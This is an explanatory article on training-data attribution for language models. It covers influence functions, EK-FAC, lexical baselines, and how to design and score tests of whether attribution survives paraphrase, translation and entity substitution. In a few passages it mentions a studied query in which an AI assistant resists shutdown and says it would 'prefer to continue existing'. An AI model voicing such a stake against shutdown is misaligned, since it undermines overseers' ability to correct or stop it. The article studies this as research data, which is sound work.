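# Testing Whether Training-Data Attribution Survives Paraphrase, Translation and Entity Substitution

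## Attribution scores and the problem of shared words

Training-data attribution scores the documents a language model learned from by how much each one contributed to a particular output. A language model assigns probabilities to text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Most of its knowledge comes from pretraining, the long first phase in which an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) to make each next token in a very large body of text more probable. Nobody can read through such a corpus to find where an answer came from. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched a corpus of 365 million web passages, about 160 billion tokens.

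People want attribution scores for debugging, choosing training data and paying the data's owners. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, had a more basic aim. They wanted to know whether a model that solves a problem, or produces text begging a user not to shut it down, is splicing together passages from its training data or drawing on something more general.

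The output under study is expressed as a query with a prompt and a completion. In one of Grosse and colleagues' queries, the prompt is "The first President of the United States was" and the completion is "George Washington". Attribution methods normally score only the completion's tokens, with the prompt as context. A supporting document is one with a high positive score for the query.

### What an influence score estimates

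Adding one more copy of a document to the corpus, or removing the document, and then retraining the model could raise or lower the probability it gives "George Washington" after that prompt. Measuring the size of that change directly requires a new training run for every document, which is impractical. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, estimate the change using only the original trained model.

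The derivation is short. Give the document $z_m$ an extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss. In a corpus of $N$ documents, $\epsilon = 1/N$ adds a copy and $\epsilon = -1/N$ takes the existing one out. The best parameters now depend on $\epsilon$:

$$\theta^{\star}(\epsilon) = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_m,\theta)$$

At the minimum the gradient is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, gives $H\,\frac{d\theta^{\star}}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z_m) = 0$, so the parameters shift at the rate $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m)$. The chain rule then turns this shift in parameters into a shift in whatever quantity one cares about. In the form that Grosse and colleagues use for language models, the influence score is

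$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) \approx -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_m,\theta)$$

where

- $\theta$ is the vector of the trained model's parameters;
- $f(\theta) = \log p(z_c \mid z_p;\theta)$ is the log-probability of the completion $z_c$ given the prompt $z_p$, and $\nabla_\theta f$ is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest;
- $L(z_m,\theta)$ is the model's loss on the document, meaning minus the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and $\nabla_\theta L$ is the direction that raises this loss fastest;
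- $G+\lambda I$ is a stand-in for the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss.

Training on a document pushes the parameters along $-\nabla_\theta L$. The formula measures how closely that push, after correction by the matrix, aligns with $\nabla_\theta f$. A positive score means that adding the document should raise the completion's log-probability, and multiplying the score by $1/N$ estimates the change from one copy. The sign convention differs between papers. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) takes $f$ to be the loss on a test example, so its helpful documents have negative scores.

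The Hessian measures how sharply the loss over the whole corpus rises as the parameters move in each direction. The push from one extra document hardly moves the parameters in directions where the loss rises sharply, because moving them would increase the loss on the rest of the corpus, but the same push moves them a long way where the loss is nearly flat. Multiplying the push by the inverse Hessian gives the displacement it would cause.

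Real networks rarely stop training at an exact minimum, so $H$ may have no usable inverse. It is therefore replaced with $G + \lambda I$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation without negative curvature, and $\lambda I$ is a small damping term that guarantees an inverse exists. The score then describes a model held close to its current parameters and outputs, and the difference between this score and the effect of actual retraining is a separate source of estimation error.

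The matrix is also very large. For $p$ parameters it has $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations, so a model with one billion parameters would need $10^{18}$ entries. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the calculation for large models. It treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's curvature from two small matrices, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the gradients at its output. A layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs then requires inverting an $M \times M$ and a $P \times P$ matrix instead of an $MP \times MP$ one. Finally, EK-FAC re-estimates the curvature along each of the resulting directions. Grosse and colleagues used it to compute scores for models of up to 52 billion parameters, but they included only the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters.

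Each candidate document needs its own gradient, and computing gradients for a whole corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining did. In one approach, Grosse and colleagues scored only the 10,000 documents with the greatest word overlap with the query, as measured by a standard search formula called TF-IDF. They warn that this biases the results and hides cases where a model generalizes between texts with few words in common. The top documents can therefore share many words with the query only because the filter excluded documents that don't. As an alternative, they scored an unfiltered sample of the corpus for many queries at once.

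### Other ways to rank documents

Gradient similarity drops or simplifies the curvature matrix and compares the query's gradient with the document's. TracIn, the best-known version, sums the dot products of the two gradients over checkpoints saved during training. Hidden-state similarity compares the model's internal activations on the two texts. Text-embedding methods compare vectors from a separate model built for search. Word-overlap methods such as TF-IDF and BM25 count shared words without using the model, and give rare words more weight.

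Only the gradient-based methods try to estimate the counterfactual. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) ranks training data by hidden-state similarity and states that its scores reflect similarity, not causation.

The families also disagree with one another. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on seven base models, each fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller, specialised dataset) for five tasks. They used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods belonged to the same family. Across families, only pairings of word overlap with text embeddings passed 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures may not carry over to pretraining, because the study used fine-tuned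 models and scored 1,000 documents at a time. Still, they are a reason not to treat a result about embeddings, such as their rankings surviving paraphrase, as evidence about influence functions.

### Stating an answer and making it likelier

A document gets a high attribution score by raising the probability of the completion. It can do this in many ways, so the top document for a factual query need not state the fact.

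Chang and colleagues compared BM25 with TrackStar, their own gradient-based method, on 5,415 facts, such as the country in which a given college is located. Each method retrieved the top ten sentences per fact from 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. BM25's top ten included a sentence stating the fact for 77% of the facts, and TrackStar's for 50%. They then trained the finished 8-billion-parameter model for one more step on a retrieved sentence and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. TrackStar did better on this measure. Its sentences raised the probability by 0.90% on average, compared with 0.41% for BM25's and 0.52% for sentences known to state the fact. This measure somewhat favors gradient methods, because a score computed from gradients at the final checkpoint roughly predicts the effect of one more training step from that checkpoint. But that bias cannot explain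 why sentences known to state the fact raised the probability less than TrackStar's sentences, which often do not state it.

Some of the retrieved passages show the mechanism more clearly. For a query about a person's native language, a top document mentioned that the person was born in Amsterdam, which makes "Dutch" a good guess. For a query about where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), the top document was the biography of a California professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. A query about the language of the word "Présent" returned a page repeating that an entry was available only in English and other languages, and the model wrongly answered "English". Other passages were noise, such as the podcast announcement ranked first for a query about the city where Cadillac was founded. Chang and colleagues found that as models grow and train for longer, the passages that influence an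 answer align more closely with those that state the fact, though not completely.

Retraining experiments suggest the same. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained a small GPT-2-type model on Wikipedia and a second one on the same text minus the sentences that mention both entities of a fact, such as Paris and France. From the second corpus they also removed sentences naming only one of the entities, if that entity was not too common. They then ran attribution on the facts that the full model had learned and the filtered one had not. Among the ten most influential sentences, 66% named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. This is partly an artefact of how the scores were scaled, which favoured very short texts, and 22% of the top sentences were fragments such as a city and a date. But the pattern is probably also partly real. Filtering only lowered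 accuracy on facts with enough support in the corpus from 20.5% to 17.3%, so either the filter missed a good deal or the model could reach many answers without a sentence that states them. The study covers small models and a single training run per corpus, which limits how much can be concluded from the percentages.

A top document that fails to state the answer is therefore no proof that the attribution is wrong.

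### Shared phrases and shared meaning

For the George Washington query, one influential text for the 52-billion-parameter model is an article about Thanksgiving, which recounts that President George Washington proclaimed a day of thanksgiving in 1789. The article contains the words "President", "George Washington" and "United States", and also conveys most of the fact in question, that Washington held the office at the start of the republic. It may score highly because the model learned from it that "George Washington" tends to follow "President", or because the model learned who was president. The ranking is the same in both cases. Breaking the score down by token does not help much, since the weight often falls on the word just before "George", where knowing the phrase and knowing the fact lead to the same prediction.

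Both kinds of support occur. For a query in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down and would "prefer to continue existing", the 20 most influential texts for an 810-million-parameter model all shared short strings of words with the query but little else. One concerned Anglican bishops in colonial America, and another a coalition crisis in Israel. The top texts for the 52-billion-parameter model shared few words with the query but much of its theme. In one, a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and in another, a man is close to death in a desert. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reports a similar contrast for a mathematical word problem. The smaller model's top document was unrelated apart from the word "clip", while the larger model's worked through the reasoning for a similar problem. A reader can tell by eye which kind of support each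 of these examples shows. The Thanksgiving article is harder to classify because it shares both words and content with the query, and such cases are probably more common.

Researchers disagree about whether gradient-based scores mostly follow form or content. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) argues that scoring against a single query biases attribution towards lexical and syntactic matches. It cites earlier studies in which the most influential examples overlapped heavily with the test input, or in which BM25, a keyword-based ranking method, did as well as influence methods. The developers of LESS, a tool that picks fine-tuning data by gradient similarity, maintain that its signal goes beyond surface form. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary data cannot settle the disagreement, because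 questions that test the same thing tend to be laid out in the same way.

They addressed this by varying either the questions or the answer format while holding the other fixed. They rewrote five question sets in seven answer formats and compared gradients across the resulting 35 datasets. Different question sets in the same format had a similarity near 0.4 after correction for noise, while the same questions in different classes of format had a similarity near zero. The result is strong for plain gradient cosines on fine-tuning examples. It does not establish how pretraining documents behave under influence functions with a curvature correction, but the same logic applies.

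Rewording a single query can test whether a document's score depends on shared words or on the fact being asked for. Changing the prompt to "The American presidency was held before anyone else by" keeps the meaning but removes most of the original words. The Thanksgiving article's score should fall if it depended on those words and largely survive if it depended on the fact. The opposite edit, "The first Vice President of the United States was" with the completion "John Adams", keeps nearly every word of the prompt but asks for a different fact, so the article ought to drop. One can count how many of the top documents remain after each edit and measure how much of their influence remains.

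Rewording a prompt leaves "George Washington" in the completion, so a document can still match on the name. Translating the prompt and completion into Korean removes that match as well. When a document supports the completion by showing a procedure, such as how to work out a sum, swapping the names and numbers has a similar effect.

A fall in the score after rewording has two possible explanations, though. The method may be picking up words that played no part in the model's answer. Or the model may have learned the phrase rather than the fact, in which case the fall correctly reflects what it learned. For example, the 810-million-parameter model may well have learned to say "continue existing" partly from text about Anglican bishops. Telling these explanations apart takes evidence other than the score, ideally from training a model without the documents in question.

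## How an invariance test is designed and scored

An invariance test runs attribution before and after an edit that should leave the relevant support unchanged, then compares the results. A careless design choice can make attribution look invariant or fragile for reasons unrelated to meaning.

### Choosing the edit

Which edit to use depends on the kind of support being tested. Rewording or translating a query preserves the fact it asks about, so documents that taught the model that fact should still score highly. Swapping the numbers in an arithmetic problem changes the question and the answer but not the procedure. A document that demonstrates the procedure should therefore keep its influence, while one that states the old answer should lose it.

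Researchers can edit either the query or the document. When they edit the query, they can prepare the original, its edited versions and any controls in advance and score them all in one pass through the pool of candidate documents, because a document's gradient does not depend on the query. Memory limits how many queries, including controls, they can score in one pass. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, scored five million documents and could not go beyond about 80 queries at a time.

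Scoring an edited document requires computing one new gradient for each edited version. The influence formula accepts any text, so an edited version need not be in the training data, in which case its score estimates the effect of adding it. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, also trained models on the edited versions. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, then made paraphrases of each article and new documents that present the same facts in different contexts. They continued the pretraining of nine open models on the whole collection. The models could not have learned these facts anywhere else, and any version that preserves the facts counts as a correct source.

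Language models usually write the paraphrases, and they make mistakes. In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) had GPT-4o-mini reword 988 prompts along with their responses. In fewer than 1% of cases, the model carried out the instruction instead of rewording it. For example, it replaced a request to translate a German sentence about a train with the English translation. This changes the task, so there is no reason to expect the original documents' scores to stay the same.

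### The completion and the answer

After rewording the prompt, a researcher can keep the original completion or let the model write a new one. Keeping the original means both sets of attribution scores are for the same answer. Generating a new one is closer to how people use a model, but the new completion may differ in content as well as wording, and the top documents can change for that reason alone.

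Hinterleitner and colleagues reworded examples from the fine-tuning data of a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They compared each reworded example's gradient with those of five candidates with high word overlap, one of which was the original. The original's gradient was the most similar in 99.3% of cases when GPT-4o-mini had reworded both the prompt and the response. When the 1.2-billion-parameter model wrote its own response to the reworded prompt, the figure was 21.8%, compared with 20% for guessing.

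Neither figure is good evidence about whether attribution follows meaning. The median response had 369 tokens and the median prompt 21, so a new response replaces most of the text and may make points the original didn't. There is little reason to expect the original to be its main source. A reworded response makes the same points and probably keeps the names, while the other four candidates were different examples, so matching on words might have done nearly as well.

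A short factual completion, such as "George Washington", can stay the same when the prompt is reworded. But a translated query needs a translated completion, and an arithmetic problem with new numbers needs a new answer.

The model must also give the same answer to both versions of the prompt. A model can get a fact right in one wording and wrong in another, and *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a system for generating paraphrases that trigger such failures, so that a model can train on them. If the model completes the reworded prompt with "Thomas Jefferson", then scores for "George Washington" apply to a completion that the model would not have produced. To catch this, one can generate an answer to each version and compare the log-probability of the fixed completion under both prompts. For their maths questions, Ruis and colleagues lowered the risk by using only types of problem that the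 model solved at least 80% of the time. However, dropping the queries that fail leaves only facts that the model recalls reliably, and the result may not hold for others.

### Re-scoring or re-ranking

A test can save compute by re-scoring only the original query's top documents against the edited query. Grosse and colleagues did this with their translated queries, re-scoring ten English documents for each. This measures how much influence those documents keep, but it can't detect other documents that have become more influential. The original ten could keep most of their influence and still fall out of the top ten if hundreds of others now score higher.

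Ranking the whole pool again reveals documents that rank high only the second time, and makes it possible to compare the complete lists. Both rankings must use the same pool. If a word-overlap filter picks the candidates separately for each query, the lists can differ simply because the filter let different documents through.

### Overlap and correlation

Write $A_k$ for the set of top $k$ documents on the original query and $B_k$ for the top $k$ on the edited one. The simplest measures are overlap and Jaccard similarity:

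$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{k}, \qquad J = \frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{|A_k \cup B_k|}$$

When two lists of $k$ documents have $m$ in common, their overlap is $m/k$. Their Jaccard similarity divides $m$ by the number of distinct documents across the two lists, so $J = m/(2k-m)$. Either measure can be computed from the other, but Jaccard is lower unless the lists are identical or share nothing. Two lists of ten documents that share five have an overlap of 0.5 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.33.

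Both measures ignore order within the list. Rank-biased overlap, which Webber and colleagues introduced in 2010, gives more weight to agreement near the top:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d \cap B_d|}{d}$$

The formula assumes a reader who goes down both lists in parallel, continuing to the next rank with probability $p$ and otherwise stopping. It gives the expected overlap at the depth where the reader stops. With $p = 0.9$, the reader covers ten ranks on average, and a smaller $p$ puts more weight on the first few documents.

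In practice, the sum has to stop at some depth. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), which compares the results of AI search tools, notes that this gives a lower bound, since agreement further down could only raise the value. With $p = 0.9$ and a cut at depth ten, the weights add up to only $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$, so two identical top-ten lists score 0.65 unless the result is rescaled. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found that breaking ties arbitrarily can also change the value substantially. Exact ties are probably rare among influence scores, except between copies of the same document, but they are more common in word counts. Web corpora also contain many near-copies, and it makes sense to merge them first, because otherwise one copy replacing another in the top ten can count as a change.

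Correlation uses the scores of all $N$ documents instead of the top of the list. If document $i$ has score $s_i$ on the original query and $s_i'$ on the edited one, the Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (s_i-\bar{s})(s_i'-\bar{s}')}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (s_i-\bar{s})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (s_i'-\bar{s}')^2}}$$

where the bars denote averages over the pool. Spearman correlation is the same calculation with ranks in place of scores. Ruis and colleagues computed Pearson correlations over all five million documents for every pair of their 80 queries.

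Influence scores are heavy-tailed, with most close to zero and a few very large, so a handful of documents can determine a Pearson correlation. Grosse and colleagues fitted a power law to the largest scores for each query, and for three of their queries the fitted distribution had an infinite standard deviation. Spearman correlation gives a swap at rank four million as much weight as a similar swap at rank four, even though the order of documents with almost no influence is mostly noise. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, also weights all ranks equally, and *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) prefers rank-biased overlap for this reason. Statistical significance doesn't help much either. With five million independent documents, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.0004, so a correlation of 0.002 would pass any usual significance test and still be negligible.

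Schoenegger and Roth calculated Spearman, Kendall and rank-biased overlap for every test item, then averaged the results. They argue that correlation over the whole training set can miss a more useful kind of agreement, which is whether two rankings place the same document higher in a given pair.

The top ten documents can change even when most of the positive influence still comes from the same documents, so overlap is worth computing at several values of $k$. In a model with 22 billion parameters, Grosse and colleagues found that the top 1% of documents accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. In a pool of five million, 1% is 50,000 documents.

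### Retention and units of information

Retention is the influence that the original top documents have on the edited query $q'$, divided by their influence on the original query $q$:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{m \in A_k} \mathcal{I}_{q'}(z_m)}{\sum_{m \in A_k} \mathcal{I}_{q}(z_m)}$$

An $R$ of 1 means the documents keep all their influence as a group. $R$ can exceed 1, and it is negative if the documents make the edited completion less likely. Because influence scores are heavy-tailed, one document can dominate both sums, so it helps to recompute $R$ without the highest-scoring document.

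Retention depends on the size of the scores, which makes it sensitive to the length of the completion. An influence score estimates a change in the log-probability of the whole completion, and a score of 1 multiplies its probability by $e \approx 2.72$. A long completion offers more to explain than a short one. Ruis and colleagues correct for this by dividing each score by the completion's information content,

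$$h(q) = -\log p(z_c \mid z_p)$$

which they measure in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. A completion with a probability of 50% carries 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 1% carries 4.6. The corrected retention is $R \cdot h(q)/h(q')$.

Suppose an English completion carries 30 nats and its Korean translation, which has more tokens, carries 60. Ten documents together add 0.6 nats to the log-probability of each. Raw retention is 1, but the documents supply 2% of the information in the English completion and 1% in the Korean one, so the corrected retention is 0.5. Dividing by the number of tokens would be a rougher correction because tokenizers split some languages into many small pieces. Once the model has produced the first piece of a word, the remaining pieces may be almost certain, so they increase the token count but add hardly any information.

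The same division also reduces the effect of changes in confidence on scores. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient of a token's log-probability contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This factor shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain. If a rewording lowers the model's confidence in a one-token answer from 99% to 90%, the factor grows tenfold, and so does every document's score if nothing else changes. The answer's information content also grows about tenfold, from 0.010 to 0.105 nats, so dividing by it nearly cancels the increase. The cancellation is less exact for answers the model considers unlikely.

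Overlap and correlation don't need this correction, because dividing all of a query's scores by the same positive number changes neither their order nor their correlation with other scores.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a researcher ranks five million documents for the George Washington query and for a reworded version, and the two top-ten lists share 6 documents. Two random sets of ten from this pool would share 0.00002 documents on average, so an overlap of 6 looks impressive.

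However, chance is the wrong comparison, so the researcher also ranks the pool for an unrelated query about the boiling point of water. Its top ten shares 2 documents with the original's, probably generic ones that score highly for many queries. Finally, the researcher ranks the pool for the original and reworded queries with BM25, the word-overlap formula that serves as the lexical baseline. BM25's two lists share 5 documents.

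| Comparison | Shared documents | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Influence scores, original and reworded query | 6 of 10 | 6/14 = 0.43 |
| Influence scores, original and unrelated query | 2 of 10 | 2/18 = 0.11 |
| BM25, original and reworded query | 5 of 10 | 5/15 = 0.33 |

Only the margin over both comparisons is informative, and in the example it is one document. The attribution lists share 6 documents after rewording, while BM25's lists share 5 and the unrelated query shares 2. Because BM25 scores documents by matching words, the rewording evidently left enough words in place for word matching to produce most of the overlap. A comparison with the unrelated query alone would miss this and make the result look like strong evidence that the scores follow meaning. Using BM25 alone could also mislead. If its lists had shared only 1 document, an overlap of 6 would look large, but it would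 mean little if the unrelated query shared 5.

A margin of one document on one query could easily be luck. The same margin averaged over 200 queries might be solid evidence, provided the researcher computes it separately for each query and reports how much it varies. Which documents persist also matters. If none of the 6 persistent documents appear in BM25's lists, the similar counts are a coincidence, and the case that attribution tracks meaning is stronger than the margin suggests.

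The baseline has to use the same text as the attribution method. Here that includes the completion as well as the prompt, because "George Washington" stays the same after the rewording and can account for some of the overlap. Li and colleagues ran their text-embedding baselines on the answer alone and on the question and answer together, and the better choice depended on the edit. For Qwen3-8B responses, one embedding method found a correct source in its top ten 43.1% of the time with the question included and 30.8% without it. After an edit that replaced many of the question's words with unrelated ones, it did so 16.6% of the time with the question and 43.0% without it. Using only the weaker version would make any attribution method look better than it is.

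### Why top documents lose score on a second query

Documents reach the top of a ranking partly because they are influential and partly because errors in the estimate happen to favor them. The errors are different on another query, so that advantage disappears. Retention can therefore fall below 1 even if the model treats the two queries exactly alike.

A simple model gives the size of the effect. Let the measured score be $s = t + e$, where $t$ is the true influence and $e$ an independent error. If both follow normal distributions centered on zero, the best guess of the true influence of a document with score $s$ is

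$$\mathbb{E}[t \mid s] = \rho s, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of the true influences and the errors. The expected score on a second query with the same true influences and fresh errors is also $\rho s$. If errors make up half the variance, the expected retention is 50% with no real change at all. Influence scores aren't normally distributed, so the exact figure will differ. When the true influences have heavier tails than the errors, the top scores are more likely to be real and shrink less.

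Lists of top-ranked documents contain noise. Ruis and colleagues report a reasoning query whose highest-ranked document was entirely unrelated to it. Grosse and colleagues noticed that documents whose influence was concentrated in a few tokens often looked irrelevant, and they marked the most extreme cases as spurious. They could not tell whether these cases came from errors in the method or from genuine influence. A researcher who wants to exclude such documents should set the exclusion rule before looking at the edited query, or the exclusions may favor one result.

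Repeated estimates remove most of the bias. One run picks the top documents, and a second, independent run measures their influence on both queries:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{m \in A_k^{(1)}} \mathcal{I}^{(2)}_{q'}(z_m)}{\sum_{m \in A_k^{(1)}} \mathcal{I}^{(2)}_{q}(z_m)}$$

The superscripts label the runs. Chance errors that put a document into $A_k^{(1)}$ don't carry over to the second run, so they no longer inflate the denominator.

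Repeated runs have to differ in whatever causes the errors. *Small edits, large models* (2026) estimates influence by tracing back through a model's fine-tuning, and its scores depend on the order in which the model saw the documents. The paper repeats the estimate ten times with different orders, because a pilot indicated that a single run can contain noise that its internal checks miss. All ten runs passed those checks with a perfect rank correlation. Yu and colleagues similarly trained three models for each dataset and averaged the results.

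Pretraining a large model several times for this test is impractical, but researchers can vary the sample of documents used to estimate the curvature matrix with little compute. Another option is to use three versions of the query. The test selects the top documents using one wording, then compares their influence on a second wording with their influence on a translation. Neither the second wording nor the translation was used to choose the documents, so the selection doesn't favor either. This doesn't correct errors that all the versions share, such as those in a document's own gradient. Unlike the selection effect, shared errors make attribution look more invariant than it is.

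Overlap is also noisy, because documents near the cutoff have similar scores and easily change rank. The overlap between two runs on the same query is a realistic maximum for the overlap after rewording. In the invented example, if two runs on the original query shared only 7 documents, an overlap of 6 after rewording would be close to that maximum.

### Reading the outcome

The clearest evidence that attribution tracks meaning is when the same documents stay influential after the query is rewritten, even though BM25, which ranks by word overlap, returns different ones. If BM25's top-ten lists for the two queries have nothing in common but the influence rankings still share six documents out of ten, shared words between query and document can't explain why those six persist. They could still be matching the query's topic rather than the specific fact.

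If the top documents keep both their influence and their BM25 ranking after the query is edited, the test can't show whether the influence depends on shared words. A single shared word can be enough to cause this. Yu and colleagues taught a language model invented functions that each return a constant, then queried it in a format that appeared in none of the documents describing those functions. BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query, still found the right ones because each function's unique name appears in both the query and its documents. A stricter edit would remove the name, if that is possible without changing the question. Alternatively, one can split the top documents by how many words they share with the edited query. If those with few shared words keep as much of their influence as the rest, its persistence probably doesn't depend on shared words.

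If the two versions produce very different lists of documents, the method may have matched surface features, the model may rely on different documents for each version, or the scores may be too noisy to produce a stable list. Repeating the estimates can identify noise, but telling the other two causes apart requires independent knowledge of which documents the model learned from.

Invented functions make it possible to know which documents are the right ones, since a model can learn a function's value only from the documents about it. With one document per function, TRAK, a gradient method that compresses gradients by random projection, found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per function, its top 50 results included fewer than 10% of the right ones. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Some of the 50 documents may have contributed little to the answer,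 but that is unlikely to explain a drop as large as TRAK's, which is mostly due to the method itself.

Li and colleagues' results are harder to interpret because they collected a new response for each version of a question. The best of their eleven retrieval baselines placed a correct source in the top ten for 55.7% of clean questions, but for 12.0% of questions rewritten in an indirect or multi-step form. The rate for their own trained ranking model fell from 77.2% to 17.7%. Some of the fall may come from models answering the rewritten questions differently or wrongly, so that the intended source no longer supported the response. Keeping the response fixed, or reporting separately on questions whose answers did not change, would distinguish this effect from a failure of the attribution methods.

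### Controls that change the meaning

An unrelated query reveals documents that score highly for everything, but not those that score highly only for a broad topic, such as early American history. The Thanksgiving article that supports "George Washington" might score highly for every rewording of the prompt because it would support almost any statement about him. A meaning-changing control tests for this by changing the fact while keeping the topic and much of the wording.

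One such control is to ask for the first Vice President, with the completion "John Adams". This also removes Washington's name from the completion, which alone could lower the article's score. A better control is the prompt "The President of the 1787 Constitutional Convention was", whose correct completion is still "George Washington". It keeps the name and the word "President" but changes the office.

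The possible explanations now predict different results. If the article's score depends on wording, it should remain higher on the Convention prompt than on the rewording, "The American presidency was held before anyone else by", which shares less wording with the original. If the score depends on the fact, it should remain higher on the rewording. If the article is generic, its score should be about the same on both. Without the control, a generic article would look the same as one that supports the fact, since both scores survive rewording.

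Ideally the control changes as many words as the rewording does, so that the size of the edit can't explain the difference in influence. A control that changes fewer words makes the test harder to pass, so a rewording that still retains more influence is stronger evidence. Ruis and colleagues used controls of this sort for their maths queries, with questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation between them.

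On the document side, Li and colleagues wrote "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic, name, style and much of its wording but remove or alter the facts that answer the questions. A method that detects only topical similarity should rank them highly. Yu and colleagues instead added distractors, which are documents in exactly the same format as the query but about irrelevant functions. With as many distractors as real sources, TRAK's success rate fell to nearly zero and EK-FAC's also dropped.

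A high score for a document that doesn't state the answer isn't always an error, since the document can still make the answer more likely. A distractor, for instance, may teach the model how to answer questions in the test's format.

Once the controls have exposed generic documents, two adjustments can reduce their effect. Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the size of the document's gradient before inspecting the top documents. This lowers the rank of documents that would change the model a lot, regardless of the direction of the change. Another option is to subtract from each score the document's average score over many unrelated queries. For arithmetic, those queries have to come from outside arithmetic, because a good worked example should help with many different sums.

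## Why an influence score can follow tokens or meaning

An influence score compares the query's gradient with the training document's. In each layer of the network, this comparison combines the similarity of the text the model has processed so far with the similarity of the text it has to predict next. Shared words or shared meaning can raise both similarities.

### Two similarities multiplied together

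Most of a language model's parameters are entries in weight matrices. At position $t$ in a text, a matrix $W$ turns an input vector $a_t$ into an output vector $s_t = W a_t$. The input vector, or activation, is what the earlier layers computed from the token at that position and those before it.

Let $F$ be the log-probability of a document, or of the completion in the case of a query. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, finds the following vector at each position:

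$$\delta_t = \frac{\partial F}{\partial s_t}$$

This is the backpropagated error, the direction in which the layer's output would have to move to raise $F$ fastest. Textbooks usually define it with the loss in place of $F$, which flips the sign for query and document alike and leaves their product unchanged. Raising the entry $W_{ij}$ changes output $i$ in proportion to input $j$, so the gradient for the whole matrix is

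$$\nabla_W F = \sum_t \delta_t\, a_t^{\top}$$

Each term is an outer product, a matrix that contains every entry of $\delta_t$ multiplied by every entry of $a_t$. To take the dot product of a query's gradient with a document's, one multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The sum rearranges into

$$\langle \nabla_W F^{q}, \nabla_W F^{m}\rangle = \sum_{t}\sum_{u} \left(a^{q}_t \cdot a^{m}_u\right)\left(\delta^{q}_t \cdot \delta^{m}_u\right)$$

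where $t$ runs over positions in the query and $u$ over positions in the document. A pair of positions adds a lot only if the layer received similar inputs at both and needed a similar change in its output at both. If either similarity is close to zero, the pair adds almost nothing. For a 20-token query and a 512-token document, each matrix contributes 10,240 pairs.

A single training step shows why the two similarities multiply. For each position $u$ in the document, training adds a small multiple of $\delta_u a_u^{\top}$ to $W$. This moves the layer's output for the query's input $a_t$ along $\delta_u$, by an amount proportional to $a_u \cdot a_t$. Training on the document therefore changes the layer's response to inputs that resemble the document's own, and this lowers the loss on the query only if training on the query would move the output in the same direction.

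The role of shared tokens is easiest to see at the very top of the network, where the error has a simple form. If the model assigns probabilities $p$ to the vocabulary and the actual next token is $y$, the error is $e_y - p$, where $e_y$ has a 1 in the place for $y$ and zeros elsewhere. For two predictions with targets $y$ and $y'$ and probabilities $p$ and $p'$,

$$(e_y - p)\cdot(e_{y'} - p') = \mathbb{1}[y = y'] - p'_{y} - p_{y'} + p\cdot p'$$

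If both texts continue with the same word and the model gave it a 10% chance each time, the result is at least 0.8. If they continue with different words, and the model gave each word a low probability in the other's place, the result is usually close to zero. In lower layers, each error has passed back through the layers above, and the errors for two different words can be similar if those layers process the words in similar ways.

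### What the curvature correction does

K-FAC, the simpler method that EK-FAC extends, uses the same two matrices for each layer. One, $A$, is the average of $aa^{\top}$ over many tokens, and the other, $S$, is the average of $\delta\delta^{\top}$. Grosse and colleagues give the inverse, which multiplies the gradient by $S^{-1}$ on one side and $A^{-1}$ on the other. Leaving out damping, each pair of positions now contributes

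$$\left(a_t^{q\,\top} A^{-1} a_u^{m}\right)\left(\delta_t^{q\,\top} S^{-1} \delta_u^{m}\right)$$

Some directions have large activations for almost any text. The correction divides a match along such a direction by a large number, so the match has little effect on the influence score, while a match along a rarely used direction has more.

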